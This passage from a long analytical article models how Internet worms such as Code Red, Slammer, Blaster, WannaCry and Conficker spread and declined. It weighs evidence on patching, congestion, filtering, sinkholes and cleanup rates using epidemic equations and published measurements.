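Solving the equations with these values shows that, at the peak, about 39% of the pool is infected, 19% has been infected and removed, 14% was protected in time, and 28% is still open to infection. Congestion has cut the spread rate to 22% of its starting value. Without congestion, R would still be about 4.5 with that many open computers. If the network had been just as congested but the protected 14% had stayed open, R would be about 1.5. So even in the model that represents human countermeasures separately, patching uninfected computers did less to turn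 the outbreak than either congestion or the worm's own depletion of the pool.

It is doubtful that Code Red's traffic slowed the worm that much. Zou and colleagues support the model by comparing I with hourly counts of infected machines seen from two networks of 65,536 addresses each, and the curves match well. But an infected computer hit such a network less than once an hour on average, so the hourly count depends on how fast each computer probes as well as on how many are infected. If probing had slowed to 22%, the count should have stopped rising while the number of infected computers was still growing. The good match is therefore hard to reconcile with the strong congestion in the model.

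The parameters are also weak evidence about causes. Zou and colleagues chose them to make the solution match the data, and they acknowledge that nobody could have known them in advance. Many combinations of γ, μ and η can match a curve with one hump, since a little more patching with a little less congestion would give much the same curve.

### How many computers were patched on July 19

The measurements are a more direct test. Moore, Shannon and Brown counted a machine as deactivated when they saw no more traffic from it. Zou and colleagues read from that team's graph that more than 150,000 of about 350,000 infected machines had been deactivated by midnight UTC, and took this as evidence of large-scale countermeasures.

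The team that measured the worm's spread was less sure. In their first analysis, *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, Moore and Shannon (2001) wrote that "many" infected machines were patched, restarted or filtered during the day. In the full study, published a year later, Moore and colleagues wrote "a few" instead.

Most of the 150,000 machines were probably not patched. According to the first analysis, the majority stopped probing in the last hour before midnight, when the worm's date check was about to end the spread. Some of them may only appear to have stopped then, because by that time the researchers had complete records only from their two small blocks of addresses. An infected machine hit one of these blocks about every 50 minutes, so a machine still probing at midnight could easily have been recorded for the last time at 23:10. The 150,000 would also include desktops that office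 workers switched off for the evening.

Restarting a computer without patching it probably accounts for few of the deactivations. With more than 300,000 computers each sending 11 probes a second, every Internet address received a probe about every 20 minutes. A restarted server would soon have been reinfected and resumed sending traffic.

When Code Red became active again on August 1, Moore and colleagues saw about 275,000 infected addresses by midnight. If owners had patched 150,000 of the 359,000 computers infected in July, only 209,000 of those could have been reinfected. The higher August count doesn't rule out that much patching, because some of the August victims could have escaped infection in July. If Zou and colleagues are right that the worm infected only 60% of the vulnerable computers, enough escaped to account for the difference.

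Kolesnichenko, Haverkort and colleagues (2016) reanalyzed the July data with standard statistical methods in *Fitting a Code-Red Virus Spread Model*. To set the number of vulnerable computers for the August outbreak, they assumed that owners had patched only a limited number in July. This agrees with "a few", but they assumed it rather than estimating it from the fit. They had no measurements of computers patched before infection, and they left out everything after 16:20 UTC, when most of the disputed deactivations occurred.

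Their fit does show that the growth curve is a poor guide to the size of the vulnerable pool. They tried starting pools from 500,000 to six million computers and got the best match, with an error of 0.2%, at about two million. Zou and colleagues had matched the same outbreak with one million. If the number of vulnerable computers is uncertain by a factor of two or more, nobody can tell from the curve how many of them owners patched in time. Some patching probably took place on July 19, but there is no good evidence that it changed the size of the outbreak much.

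### The outbreak in discrete steps

Chen, Gao and Kwiat, in *Modeling the Spread of Active Worms*, follow the outbreak in steps instead of as a smooth flow. In each step, an infected computer sends r probes. Owners clean a share d of the infected computers without patching them and patch a share p of all vulnerable computers, infected or not. If n computers are infected at step i, then at the next step there are

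n′ = (1 − d − p)n + [(1 − p)^i · N − n] · [1 − (1 − 1/2^32)^(rn)]

The first term is the number of computers still infected after cleaning and patching. The first bracket is the number still open to infection, which is all the unpatched computers minus those already infected. The last bracket is the chance that at least one of the rn probes hits a given address. Two probes that hit the same computer in one step count as one infection.

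A newly infected computer starts probing only at the next step, so the model can include the time an infection takes. In a test with one million vulnerable computers, 10,000 infected at the start, and 30 seconds per infection, the worm infected 90% of the computers in about six minutes. A separate simulation program gave the same curve, while the continuous equation gave a time of five minutes.

Chen and colleagues also present a case in which the two models differ greatly. With five new infections and one removal per infected computer in each step, the continuous model settles at 80% of the pool and theirs at 47.5%. This case exaggerates the difference, because a removal rate of one per step means that owners clean every infected computer before the next step. For Code Red, Chen and colleagues use one-second steps, in which hardly any computer changes state, and the two models give nearly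 the same results.

Their values for Code Red are 500,000 vulnerable computers, two probes a second, a cleaning rate d of 0.00002 per second and a patching rate p of 0.000002 per second. On average, an infection lasts about 14 hours before someone cleans the computer, while a vulnerable computer waits almost six days before someone patches it. About 16% of the pool is patched in the first day, and at this rate patching alone would need about two weeks to bring R below 1. The number of infected computers dips only slightly after a day.

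These values reproduce the number of infected computers better than the timing. They imply a K of 0.84 an hour, less than half the value Staniford and colleagues fitted, so in the model the worm takes more than 17 hours to spread from one computer to half the pool. The real worm had finished spreading by then. A faster worm would have left even less time for patching.

### Delivering patches faster

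If owners are too slow to patch their computers, software might do it automatically. Shakkottai and Srikant assume that every computer requests the patch as soon as it exists and that the patch also removes the worm. The only limit is then how fast the servers can deliver copies. From the Code Red data they derive a rate of 7,800 patches every 33 minutes, or about 14,000 an hour. (They also mention 15,000 patches in eight hours, which doesn't fit that rate.) With 25 computers infected at the start, the outbreak peaks after about seven and a half hours with 230,000 infected, and the servers need about 25 hours to reach every computer.

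Shakkottai and Srikant conclude that patching from a fixed number of servers is futile. They argue that a pool ten times as large takes the servers ten times as long to patch, but takes the worm only 2.3/K longer to infect. If the pool is large enough, the worm will therefore always infect it before the servers can patch it.

That is true as the pool grows without limit, but real pools are finite, and operators can add servers. Since the servers supply patches to infected and uninfected computers alike, patching doesn't directly change the infected share of the unpatched computers. It slows the worm by making unpatched computers harder to find. If delivery takes L hours, the unpatched share of the pool falls steadily from 1 to 0, so it averages one half. The ratio of infected to uninfected computers among the unpatched can therefore grow by a factor of at most e^(KL/2). These results come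 from putting higher delivery rates into Shakkottai and Srikant's solution.

| Patches delivered per hour | Time to reach the whole pool | Most computers infected at once |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 26 hours | 230,000 |
| 28,000 | 13 hours | 80,000 |
| 56,000 | 6.4 hours | 1,400 |
| 140,000 | 2.6 hours | 70 |

Four times the capacity would have been enough to turn a mass outbreak into a minor one. But this result relies on a weak assumption, that every computer requests the patch at once. Microsoft's servers had offered the Code Red patch for 23 days before July 19, and most of the affected owners hadn't installed it. More servers would not have helped them. Moore and Shannon also report that Code Red infected the Windows Update site, so the delivery system itself was not safe from the worm.

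Automatic updates avoid the wait for owners to install a patch, and they help most before the worm appears. Suppose the 360,000 computers had installed the patch automatically from June 26, taking a week on average. By July 19, only about 13,500 would still have been vulnerable. K would have fallen from 1.8 to 0.07 an hour, and the worm would have needed almost six days to infect half of the remaining computers. For Slammer, six months of such updates would have left almost no computers to infect. But this assumes that every computer receives updates, and those that don't remain vulnerable.

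Another way to add capacity is to let every patched computer pass the patch on. Shakkottai and Srikant propose that unpatched computers ask others at random whether they have the patch, and check each copy against a digital fingerprint from the software maker. The patch then spreads exponentially, like the worm. The outcome depends on v, the speed at which the patch spreads relative to the worm.

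The simulations start with ten patched computers and 25 infected ones. If the patch and the worm spread equally fast (v = 1), the outbreak peaks at 110,000 infected computers and ends after about 14 hours. If the patch spreads twice as fast (v = 2), the outbreak peaks at 1,800 and ends after about five hours. For v above 1, the peak grows only in proportion to N^(1/v), where N is the number of computers in the vulnerable pool. At v = 2, this is the square root of N.

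The peak is also proportional to the number of computers infected when the patch comes out. Delaying the patch by an hour and 20 minutes would let Code Red grow tenfold first, raising the peak at v = 2 to about 18,000. Shakkottai and Srikant tested the scheme only in simulations. It would hardly have worked against Slammer, because each patched computer would have had to pass the patch to another every 12 seconds just to keep pace. Shakkottai and Srikant suggest limiting how fast computers can open new connections, which slows the worm and so raises v.

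### Worms released to patch computers

A worm can also carry the patch. It enters through the same vulnerability as the harmful worm, removes that worm and fixes the vulnerability. In the equations, this is the same as passing the patch between computers, except that nobody requests it. Shakkottai and Srikant mention an earlier numerical comparison in which filtering the harmful worm's traffic was as effective as a patching worm only if the filters covered 89% of computers.

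The calculation leaves out the traffic that a patching worm adds to the network. To overtake the harmful worm, it has to probe at least as fast, and every computer it patches becomes another source of probes. A patching worm running on 360,000 computers and probing at Code Red's rate would send about four million probes a second, as many as Code Red sent at its peak. It would also keep probing after the harmful worm was gone, unless it was programmed to stop.

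Welchia, also known as Nachi, appeared in August 2003, a week after Blaster, a worm that attacked Windows computers. Welchia exploited the same vulnerability, deleted Blaster, and tried to download Microsoft's patch and restart the computer. Its search for targets overloaded many networks, it restarted machines for a change their owners had not agreed to, and administrators had to remove it as well.

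Hajime, a worm that researchers discovered in 2016, spreads among poorly secured cameras, routers and similar devices. It blocks several of the entry points for Mirai, a worm used to overload websites with traffic. But it doesn't repair the underlying weakness, and it runs only in memory, so restarting the device removes Hajime and its protection. The next worm to probe the device can then take it over.

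## How Code Red, Slammer and Blaster declined

Moore and colleagues measured how many owners patched their servers after the Code Red outbreak had peaked. Every day from July 24 to August 28, 2001, they picked 10,000 of the 359,000 infected addresses at random, contacted the web server at each one and checked whether it had the patch.

In the last week of July, the number of patched servers rose by only 1.5% a day, despite wide news coverage of the worm's expected return on August 1. Read literally, that rate means the patched share rose from about 29% to 32%. Once the worm was spreading again, the share doubled to 64%. The patched share varied greatly between countries.

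| Country | Infected addresses on July 19 | Patched by August 14 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 157,694 | 60% |
| South Korea | 37,948 | 20% |
| China | 18,141 | 13% |
| Taiwan | 15,124 | 15% |
| Canada | 12,469 | 58% |
| United Kingdom | 11,918 | 66% |
| Germany | 11,762 | 56% |
| Australia | 8,587 | 37% |
| Japan | 8,282 | 39% |
| Netherlands | 7,771 | 46% |

Moore and colleagues blame poor communication with countries where English isn't the main language. But German owners patched more often than Australian ones, so language can't be the whole explanation.

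The average for the ten countries, weighted by infected addresses, is about 48%, well below 64%. The 64% figure is undated, so it may come from later in August.

Both figures cover only servers that answered, and many didn't. Almost none of the addresses belonging to AOL, a large Internet provider, answered. Some of the computers that didn't answer were probably switched off or behind a filter, so the worm couldn't reach them either. Leaving them out makes the share of computers the worm could still infect look larger than it was. Others had moved to a new address and may still have been vulnerable.

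### How far 64% was from the threshold

The next table is calculated from the survey's figures, assuming that the servers that answered were typical of the whole pool and that K was 1.8 per hour before anyone patched.

| Share of the pool patched | K per hour | Code Red dies out if infections last less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8 | 33 minutes |
| 32% (end of July) | 1.2 | 49 minutes |
| 48% (ten countries, August 14) | 0.94 | 64 minutes |
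| 64% (highest figure) | 0.65 | 93 minutes |

With 64% of the pool patched, owners would still have had to remove each infection within about an hour and a half on average to bring R down to one. If every infected computer had been an office desktop whose user switched it off after nine hours, which also deleted the worm, R would have been almost six.

The worm's return on August 1 gives two other estimates of how many computers were still vulnerable. Staniford and colleagues fitted a K of 0.7 for that day, which means the pool had shrunk to 39% of its July size. The second estimate uses the peak rate of new infections, which is KN/4 in the SI model. Because K is proportional to N, the peak rises with the square of the pool's size. New infections peaked at just under 30,000 an hour (500 a minute), a quarter of July's 2,000 a minute, which means about half the pool was left.

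According to the survey, however, 68% of the servers were still unpatched. Both estimates from the outbreak are lower, probably because they exclude every computer that the worm couldn't reach, patched or not. Some Internet providers had temporarily blocked web traffic to and from their customers, and some owners had presumably switched off web servers they didn't need. Staniford and colleagues concluded that owners had "fixed" slightly more than half the systems, but patching probably accounts for only part of that.

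### Why addresses are a poor count of computers

A pool half the size of July's is hard to reconcile with the 275,000 infected addresses that Moore and colleagues saw on August 1, unless different computers were online at different hours or some appeared under several addresses.

The second problem grew with time, which is why the two million addresses seen in the first half of August far exceeded the 143,000 active at once. Moore and colleagues checked this by comparing, for small blocks of neighbouring addresses, the total number of infected addresses over two weeks with the largest number active within any two hours. In some blocks the numbers were equal, so each infected computer had kept its address. In many more, the total was up to 15 times as high, because the same few computers kept changing address.

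Address counts can also be too low, because many homes and companies have several computers behind one public address, and several infections can then be counted as one. Moore and colleagues tried to recognise shared addresses by their higher probing rate, but the speed of individual computers and connections varied too much. The count for the busiest ten minutes also excludes computers that were off at the time, such as office desktops outside working hours. The true number of infected computers was therefore probably above 143,000, but far below two million.

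### What else reduced Code Red

Code Red's most abrupt declines happened because it was programmed to stop spreading after the 19th of each month. It spread from the 1st to the 19th, attacked the White House website until the 28th, and then did nothing until the next month. Staniford and colleagues reported in 2002 that it grew stronger with each monthly return, for reasons they didn't know. If patching had been eliminating the worm, each return should have been weaker.

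Code Red II, which appeared on August 4, 2001, competed with Code Red for the same servers. It restarted each computer a day after infecting it, which would also have deleted any copy of Code Red from memory. It crashed computers running Windows NT, an older version of Windows, instead of infecting them. Staniford and colleagues write that this competition suppressed Code Red for a while. Code Red II was programmed to stop on October 1, and Code Red recovered after that.

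Moore and colleagues couldn't see this change from their block of unused addresses, because they recorded which hosts were probing but not which worm was responsible. Code Red II ran several times as many probing threads as Code Red but aimed most of its probes at nearby networks, so the total rate of probes reaching the unused block hardly changed. An observer who tracked only Code Red could have mistaken its decline in August for the effect of patching, when Code Red II had taken over many of the same unpatched servers.

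The combined activity of the two worms didn't change significantly between August and October 1, as one would expect if owners had mostly stopped patching and about a third of the servers stayed vulnerable.

Someone later re-released Code Red II with a new end date. About 80% of the resulting infections disappeared when Blaster broke out in August 2003, although Blaster used a different vulnerability. Owners cleaning up after Blaster presumably also installed old patches or reinstalled Windows.

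### Blaster's fast decline and long survival

Blaster began to spread on August 11, 2003, 26 days after Microsoft published the patch. Researchers tracked it by monitoring an unused block of about 16 million addresses. At first the number of infected computers doubled every nine minutes, so K was about 4.6 per hour. In the busiest 24 hours, about 106,000 different addresses probed the block. But the hourly count began to fall within eight hours of the start, and over the next four days it halved roughly every 12 hours.

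The number of infected computers levelled off before reaching zero, which would have taken a little over eight days at that rate. A year later, up to 4,100 infected addresses a day, about 4% of the original peak, were still probing the same block.

A half-life of 12 hours means that infections stayed visible from the unused block for 17 hours on average, or less if the worm was still infecting new computers. Owners probably didn't patch and clean their computers that quickly. Organisations also blocked the traffic that Blaster used, so computers behind their filters dropped out of the count while still infected. Welchia, the patching worm, can't explain the early decline because it didn't appear until August 18.

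Many infected computers must have been invisible from outside. In January 2004, Microsoft released a tool that removed Blaster and installed the patch, and the company reported that the tool had cleaned eight million computers that month, 75 times the highest daily count of infected addresses from the unused block. Yet the number of infected addresses probing the block hardly changed. The tool seems to have missed most of the computers still spreading the worm across the Internet.

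Blaster survived partly by spreading to new computers. Almost none of the addresses infected in 2004 had been infected in the original outbreak. Computers changing addresses could explain this, but the researchers also compared blocks of 65,536 addresses, which a computer is less likely to leave. Of the blocks with infections in 2004, 37% had shown none during the outbreak. So the worm kept infecting new computers as owners cleaned or scrapped old ones. In the model with new unpatched computers, this is the state in which infections and removals balance and R stays close to 1.

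According to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies of Blaster a day in 2005, but few of them from computers with Service Pack 2, a major 2004 update to Windows XP. The update turned on a firewall by default and also included the earlier patches, so the low number of infections on those computers doesn't show how much the firewall contributed.

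### How Slammer disappeared

Slammer infected nearly every vulnerable server within ten minutes, but it took many years to disappear. Ullrich (2016), in *Take Back Wednesday?*, measured the decline using firewall logs that volunteers share with the SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that monitors attacks. In 2003 and 2004, between 20,000 and 30,000 addresses a day were probing for the vulnerability Slammer exploited. By early March 2011, there were about 140.

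The decline wasn't smooth. In *Internet Background Radiation Revisited*, Wustrow, Karir and colleagues found a surge of Slammer traffic in February 2008, five years after the outbreak. They checked the packets' contents to confirm that it was Slammer, and called its return at such a scale "puzzling".

The threshold helps to explain why so few infected servers could keep the worm going. At 4,000 probes a second, an infected server sends about 346 million probes a day, or roughly one for every 12 of the 2^32 possible addresses. If infections lasted a day, Slammer could sustain itself with about 12 or 13 vulnerable servers in reach. If they lasted two weeks, one would be enough. With so few servers, the worm could still die out by chance, but a few hundred servers whose owners restarted them without patching them could have kept it alive for a very long time.

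New vulnerable servers also kept appearing. In InformationWeek's *Oldies But Goodies*, security specialist Ollmann explained that people often restore a crashed server from an old backup without the patch, and Slammer can then infect it again. The same problem led Märtens and colleagues to use the SIS model for long outbreaks.

Most of the remaining Slammer traffic vanished within days in March 2011. *Port 1434* (Shortt, 2011) gives daily figures from the same firewall logs. They show an average of 52,000 Slammer probes a day from 136 addresses between March 1 and 8, and 1,200 a day from 39 addresses between March 12 and 20. Probes fell by 98% but sources by only 72%, so the worm must have disappeared from the busiest servers. A reader at a German university reported that a single address had sent two-thirds of the Slammer traffic reaching his network just before the fall.

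Nobody found the cause of the drop. Kaspersky's *The decline and fall of Slammer?* describes a similar one, from 711 infected computers on March 8 to 296 on March 12. Kaspersky considered Microsoft's monthly patches, published at about the same time, but none of them concerned the database software that Slammer attacked, and the owners of the infected servers had already ignored a patch from 2002. The earthquake in Japan was an unlikely cause, since Slammer had little presence there. Kaspersky also doubted that an internet provider had started filtering the traffic, because the worm declined in many countries and no single provider operated in all of them. But if a few servers sent most of the probes, several owners or local providers could have caused the drop without coordinating.

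In 2016, Ullrich still saw about 50 addresses a day probing for the vulnerability. On the day he checked, 28 remained after he excluded known research projects, and he couldn't tell whether any of them were infected.

In early 2023, network researcher John Kristoff monitored about 300 widely distributed systems for several weeks and received no Slammer packets, as he describes in APNIC's *Slammer* (2023). If each system had one address, a single infected server sending 4,000 random probes a second would have hit one of them about once an hour. Slammer's faulty random number generator makes this estimate less exact, but weeks without a hit are strong evidence that the worm was extinct on the open Internet. Copies might survive on private networks or behind filters.

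Some of those filters date from 2003. Twenty years after the outbreak, Kristoff found that Northwestern University was still blocking the port Slammer had used. At DePaul University, he had limited this type of outgoing traffic to a tenth of a computer's connection speed. Such a limit lowers the worm's probing rate, and therefore K, even if nobody patches the server.

Slammer needed only about a dozen vulnerable servers to keep spreading, so it could have survived even if 99.9% of the original 75,000 had been closed. Filters and the replacement of old servers probably account for much of the remaining decline, though nobody measured how much each contributed. Slammer's extinction therefore doesn't show that every owner eventually patched.

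### WannaCry's kill switch

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, broke out on May 12, 2017, two months after Microsoft released a patch for the vulnerability it used. Before spreading, each new copy tried to contact a certain web address and shut itself down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that nobody had registered the address and registered it the same day, which stopped most of the spread within hours.

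In the model, the kill switch reduced K without changing the number of vulnerable computers. It didn't help computers that couldn't reach the address, such as those on networks without direct Internet access, and it protected against only one program. In June 2017, another destructive worm, NotPetya, used the same vulnerability to spread inside company networks. Patching would have closed that route as well.

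Two months after the patch was released, owners had still left enough computers unpatched for WannaCry to cause a large outbreak, and most of those computers were still vulnerable when the spread slowed. The outbreak's rapid end is therefore not evidence that owners had patched enough computers.

### Patching in two waves

Seeing how patching and worms affect each other requires following the same computers before and after a worm appears. Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, did this for 891 web servers that used OpenSSL, a free software library for encrypted connections. On July 30, 2002, OpenSSL's developers announced a flaw that let attackers take over a server. Rescorla tested the servers for it twice a day.

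On the first day, 16% of the servers were fixed, but after two weeks more than two-thirds were still vulnerable. The share of vulnerable servers during the first four weeks followed the curve

V = 60 + 36e^(−0.11t)

where V is a percentage and t is the number of days since the announcement. If everyone patched at the same constant rate, the curve would fall to zero. Instead it levelled off at 60%, because the remaining owners did nothing.

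The remaining owners had still not patched the flaw in mid-September, when the Slapper worm began to exploit it. A second wave of patching followed, which Rescorla projected would leave 32% of the servers vulnerable. He divides owners into three groups of roughly equal size: those who patch when a flaw becomes public, those who wait until someone exploits it, and those who never patch.

Donelan (2004) had noticed a similar pattern and described it on a mailing list for network operators as the "40/40 rule": about 40% of owners patch before an attack and another 40% afterwards. The observation was informal, but the share of machines patched against Code Red also doubled after the worm returned.

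Rescorla studied only one flaw and found his servers through a search engine, so the exact shares may not apply elsewhere. He had expected these owners to be more careful than most, because they ran security software on servers that were always exposed to the Internet. They could also have easily removed the danger without the patch by switching off an outdated version of the encryption protocol, but no more than ten servers ever appeared to be protected this way.

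Patching depended heavily on who ran the server. After 27 days, 71% of the servers on networks with one to four servers in the sample were still vulnerable, compared with 15% at Verio, the largest hosting company in the sample. Another hosting company, Alabanza, patched none of its servers before Slapper and all of them afterwards. A few administrators at hosting companies could therefore patch many servers at once, while small operators each had to patch their own.

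If 32% of vulnerable computers stay unpatched, patching can bring a worm below the epidemic threshold only if R is at most about three before any are patched. With infections lasting a day, R was 43 for Code Red and about 6,000 for Slammer. Patching after these outbreaks began protected many computers and reduced the number that could be reinfected, but it cannot have ended either outbreak unless owners also removed infections within a few hours for Code Red, or within about a minute for Slammer.

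## Conficker's decline over six years

Conficker infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008, and researchers counted its infections for almost six years. Its operator could no longer change it for most of that time. Conficker is therefore the best-documented case of a worm declining through patching, cleaning and the replacement of old computers.

### How updates reopened the pool

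On October 23, 2008, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw that let attackers take over a Windows computer across a network. Attackers were already using the flaw, so Microsoft didn't wait for its monthly release date. Conficker appeared 29 days after the patch. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, the number of infected computers probing one monitored network rose overnight from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000. Most of the original 3,000 carried older malware. By late December the worm had infected between 1 and 1.5 million computers. In January, about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

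Installing the patch made a computer permanently immune to the first version of Conficker. On December 29 the operator released a second version, which also spread through USB drives and by guessing the passwords of shared folders. The patch blocked neither method, so a fully patched computer with the password "123456" was vulnerable again. USB drives also carried the worm to computers that it couldn't reach over the Internet.

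Patching had been lowering the open share s in the equation R = Ks/γ, but the new version raised it. If owners had patched 70% of the pool and the new version could infect half of the patched computers in another way, the open share would jump from 30% to 65%, and R would more than double. The worm's updates also lowered the removal rate γ by switching off Windows updates and antivirus programs and blocking security websites. Some owners saved their files on a USB drive before cleaning a computer, then reinfected it when they plugged the drive back in.

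| Version | First seen | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| A | November 21, 2008 | spreads through the Windows flaw |
| B | December 29, 2008 | adds USB drives and weak passwords |
| B++ | February 16, 2009 | adds a second way to receive updates |
| C | late February 2009 | infected computers pass updates to each other |
| E | April 7, 2009 | installs fake antivirus software, deletes itself on May 3 |

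### Cutting off the operator

Every day, each computer infected with version A or B generated the same list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The operator needed to register only one of these names to reach them all. But researchers reverse-engineered the worm and learned to calculate the lists in advance. From early 2009, the Conficker Working Group, an informal alliance of Microsoft, security researchers and the organisations that manage domain names, registered or blocked every name before the operator could use it.

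Shortly before defenders began registering Conficker's domain names, the security company FireEye had tried the same method against Srizbi, a network of infected computers that sent spam. FireEye registered Srizbi's domain names for about two weeks, then ran out of money, and the operators regained control. For Conficker, ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names worldwide, waived its fees.

The group pointed many of the names to sinkholes, which are servers that defenders put where infected computers look for instructions. A sinkhole records the address of each computer that connects and sends no commands. National response teams use such records to find infected computers and get them cleaned, according to NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cyber security centre.

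In March 2009 the group failed to block a few domain names, and the operator upgraded nearly a million computers to version C. This version generated 50,000 names a day, and each computer tried 500 of them. The operator could now reach only 1% of these computers in a day through a single missed name, but the group needed registries in more than 100 countries to cooperate. Blocking names also couldn't stop the computers from passing updates to each other, which is how the operator installed the fake antivirus software in April. The operator then sent no further updates.

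The Working Group blocked the domain names that the attacker used to control Conficker. This didn't close any vulnerabilities or remove any copies, so infected computers went on infecting others. In May 2009 the security company Symantec estimated 50,000 infections a day, some of them reinfections. But the blocking did turn Conficker back into a fixed worm, one its operator could not change, so the later decline shows what patching, cleaning and replacing computers achieved under those conditions. Police in several countries arrested people linked to the fake antivirus software in 2011, after the decline had begun.

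A worm can become active again if nobody keeps its domain names blocked, as happened with Retadup, which spreads through USB drives. In 2019, French police took over its control servers and sent a command that deleted it from more than 850,000 computers. Copies survived on USB drives and on computers without Internet access. According to CNews' *Побежденный семь лет назад червь Retadup снова заражает устройства в России* (2026), unknown attackers registered the old names again in 2024, and the surviving copies now download newer malware. The security company Kaspersky blocked about 15,000 Retadup attacks between January and September 2026.

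### Counting infections by the hour

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (*Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, 2015) used the sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how fast Conficker declined. The records contain about 178 million different IP addresses a year, far more than the number of infected computers. German Internet connections typically got a new address every 24 hours, while Dutch ones could keep theirs for months. A weekly count of addresses would therefore have made Germany look much more heavily infected than it was.

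The researchers instead used the average number of addresses per hour. This count leaves out many infected computers, but if it always includes the same fraction, that fraction does not affect the rate of decline.

Sinkhole failures caused sudden drops in the count, so the researchers discarded the 10% of weekly values furthest from the median of the surrounding two months. They left out India, where providers put many customers behind one address, and Malaysia, where the count fluctuated for months, probably because of filtering. For the remaining 62 countries, they divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers.

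They then fitted a curve in two pieces to each country's data. Until the peak, at time t_P, the number of infected computers is

M / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

and after the peak it is

H · e^(−λ(t − t_P))

Here r is the growth rate, M is the level the growth curve approaches, t₀ is the time when it reaches half of M, H is the height of the peak, and λ is the weekly rate of decline. The first piece is the logistic curve of the SI model. In the second, the same percentage of infections disappears every week.

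Asghari and colleagues chose this curve to describe the spread and don't claim that it explains it. They also tried the SIR model, but it fitted almost all countries less well, and for some countries very different parameter values gave equally good fits. The SIR model also rules out reinfection, which was a serious problem for some companies. The two-piece curve accounted for at least 95% of the variation in every country. The declines were smooth, with no lasting drops such as a successful cleanup campaign might cause. China's count did drop suddenly in late 2010, possibly because many computers there switched to a newer type of address that the sinkhole couldn't detect.

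In most countries, infections peaked around the end of 2010, two years after the patch and more than a year and a half after the last update to the worm. Asghari and colleagues conclude that Conficker had run out of computers to infect. Consistent with this, infections tended to peak earlier in countries where they had grown faster.

### A half-life of 77 weeks

In the median country, the decay rate λ was 0.009 a week. At that rate, the number of infected computers falls by 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or 37%, a year and halves every (ln 2)/0.009 = 77 weeks. Nearly a million computers were still infected after six years. At the median rate, that number would take ln(1,000,000)/0.009 = 1,535 weeks, or about 30 years, to fall to one.

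| Weekly decline (λ) | Fall in a year | Half-life | From a million computers to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (slow countries) | 23% | 139 weeks | 53 years |
| 0.009 (median) | 37% | 77 weeks | 30 years |
| 0.013 (fast countries) | about 50% | about a year | about 20 years |

The worldwide total would probably take longer to fall than the median suggests, because countries with slow declines account for a growing share of the remaining infections.

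Counts from about 2015 roughly fit the median rate. DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* gives more than 700,000 infected addresses nearly seven years after the outbreak, and Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* gives more than 600,000. However, *Kaaos iski yllättäen*, an article in the Finnish newspaper Ilta-Sanomat, cites a New York Times estimate of about 500,000 infections in 2019. A decline of 37% a year would have left only about 110,000 by then. These counts may not be comparable, so they don't prove that the decline slowed. A slowdown would be unsurprising, though, because attentive owners clean their computers first, and the infections that remain are on computers that no one maintains.

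Trend Micro's security software blocked Conficker about 290,000 times in 2015, 300,000 times in 2016, and 330,000 times in 2017 by the time Dark Reading's *Conficker* appeared. These numbers cover only one company's customers and can't be converted into a count of surviving infections.

### Declining slowly while still spreading

Asghari and colleagues call λ the cleanup rate, but in the threshold equation the number of infected computers falls at the rate γ − Ks, which is removals minus new infections. If the worm had stopped spreading, a λ of 0.009 would mean that infections lasted 111 weeks on average. Since it was still spreading, owners must have been removing infections faster than that.

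Two figures from 2009 give a rough estimate of how quickly owners were removing the worm. Dark Reading's *Conficker Showdown* reported that the number of infected computers had stayed at about 6 million since the summer. If the worm was still infecting 50,000 computers a day, as Symantec had estimated in May, owners must also have been removing it from about 50,000 a day. The average infection would then have lasted 120 days, and the removal rate γ would have been about 6% a week.

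The other figure comes from version C, which fell from more than a million addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December, or about 3% a week. The Rendon Group lists ways for this version to update itself but none for infecting new computers, so its decline should be almost entirely due to removals.

If owners had kept removing 3% to 6% of infections a week, a net decline of 0.9% a week would put R between 0.7 and 0.85. New infections would have replaced most of those that owners removed. Halving the number of open computers would then have made the decline two to four times as fast, even if nobody cleaned infected computers any sooner. But γ probably fell after 2009, as attention faded and the more careful owners finished cleaning. In that case R was lower, and further patching would have helped less.

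### What explained the differences between countries

At the peak, the hourly count ranged from 0.01% of broadband subscribers in some countries to more than 1% in others. Part of this difference came from how many people used Windows XP or Vista, the main versions that Conficker could infect. After correcting for this, Asghari and colleagues found that a country's ICT development index (a measure of Internet access, use and skills) and its share of unlicensed software together explained 78% of the variation in peak height on a logarithmic scale.

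Countries one standard deviation below average in ICT development had 2.2 times as many infections per XP or Vista user as countries one standard deviation above, with unlicensed software use held constant. With ICT development held constant, countries one standard deviation above average in unlicensed software use had 5.5 times as many infections per user as those one standard deviation below.

Disabled updates may explain the second result. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often switch off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable Windows. This leaves the flaw unpatched and keeps them from receiving Microsoft's removal tool. But the data are national averages, so they don't show that the infected computers were the ones with unlicensed software. Countries where such software is common may also have older computers or fewer trained administrators, and the ICT index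 only partly corrects for these differences. Comparing licensed and unlicensed computers within the same country would be a better test of cause.

These correlations concern the peak and don't explain how fast Conficker declined afterward. Belarus had the fastest decline, even though its peak was well above the median. A country's decline correlated only weakly (0.26) with how quickly its users abandoned XP and Vista. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of these systems, which suggests that owners of infected computers were less likely than others to upgrade or replace their machines.

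Conficker did not decline clearly faster in countries with national anti-botnet centres than in countries without them. If the centres had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one 54% of the time. The centres helped people clean infected computers. Germany's, for example, identified infected customers, warned them through their Internet providers and offered removal tools and a call centre.

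This is weak evidence that the centres were useless. Only a few countries had one, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010. Providers may have ignored warnings because Conficker seemed harmless without its operator. Asghari and colleagues consider ignoring them a mistake, since 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous program, also appeared in the Conficker records.

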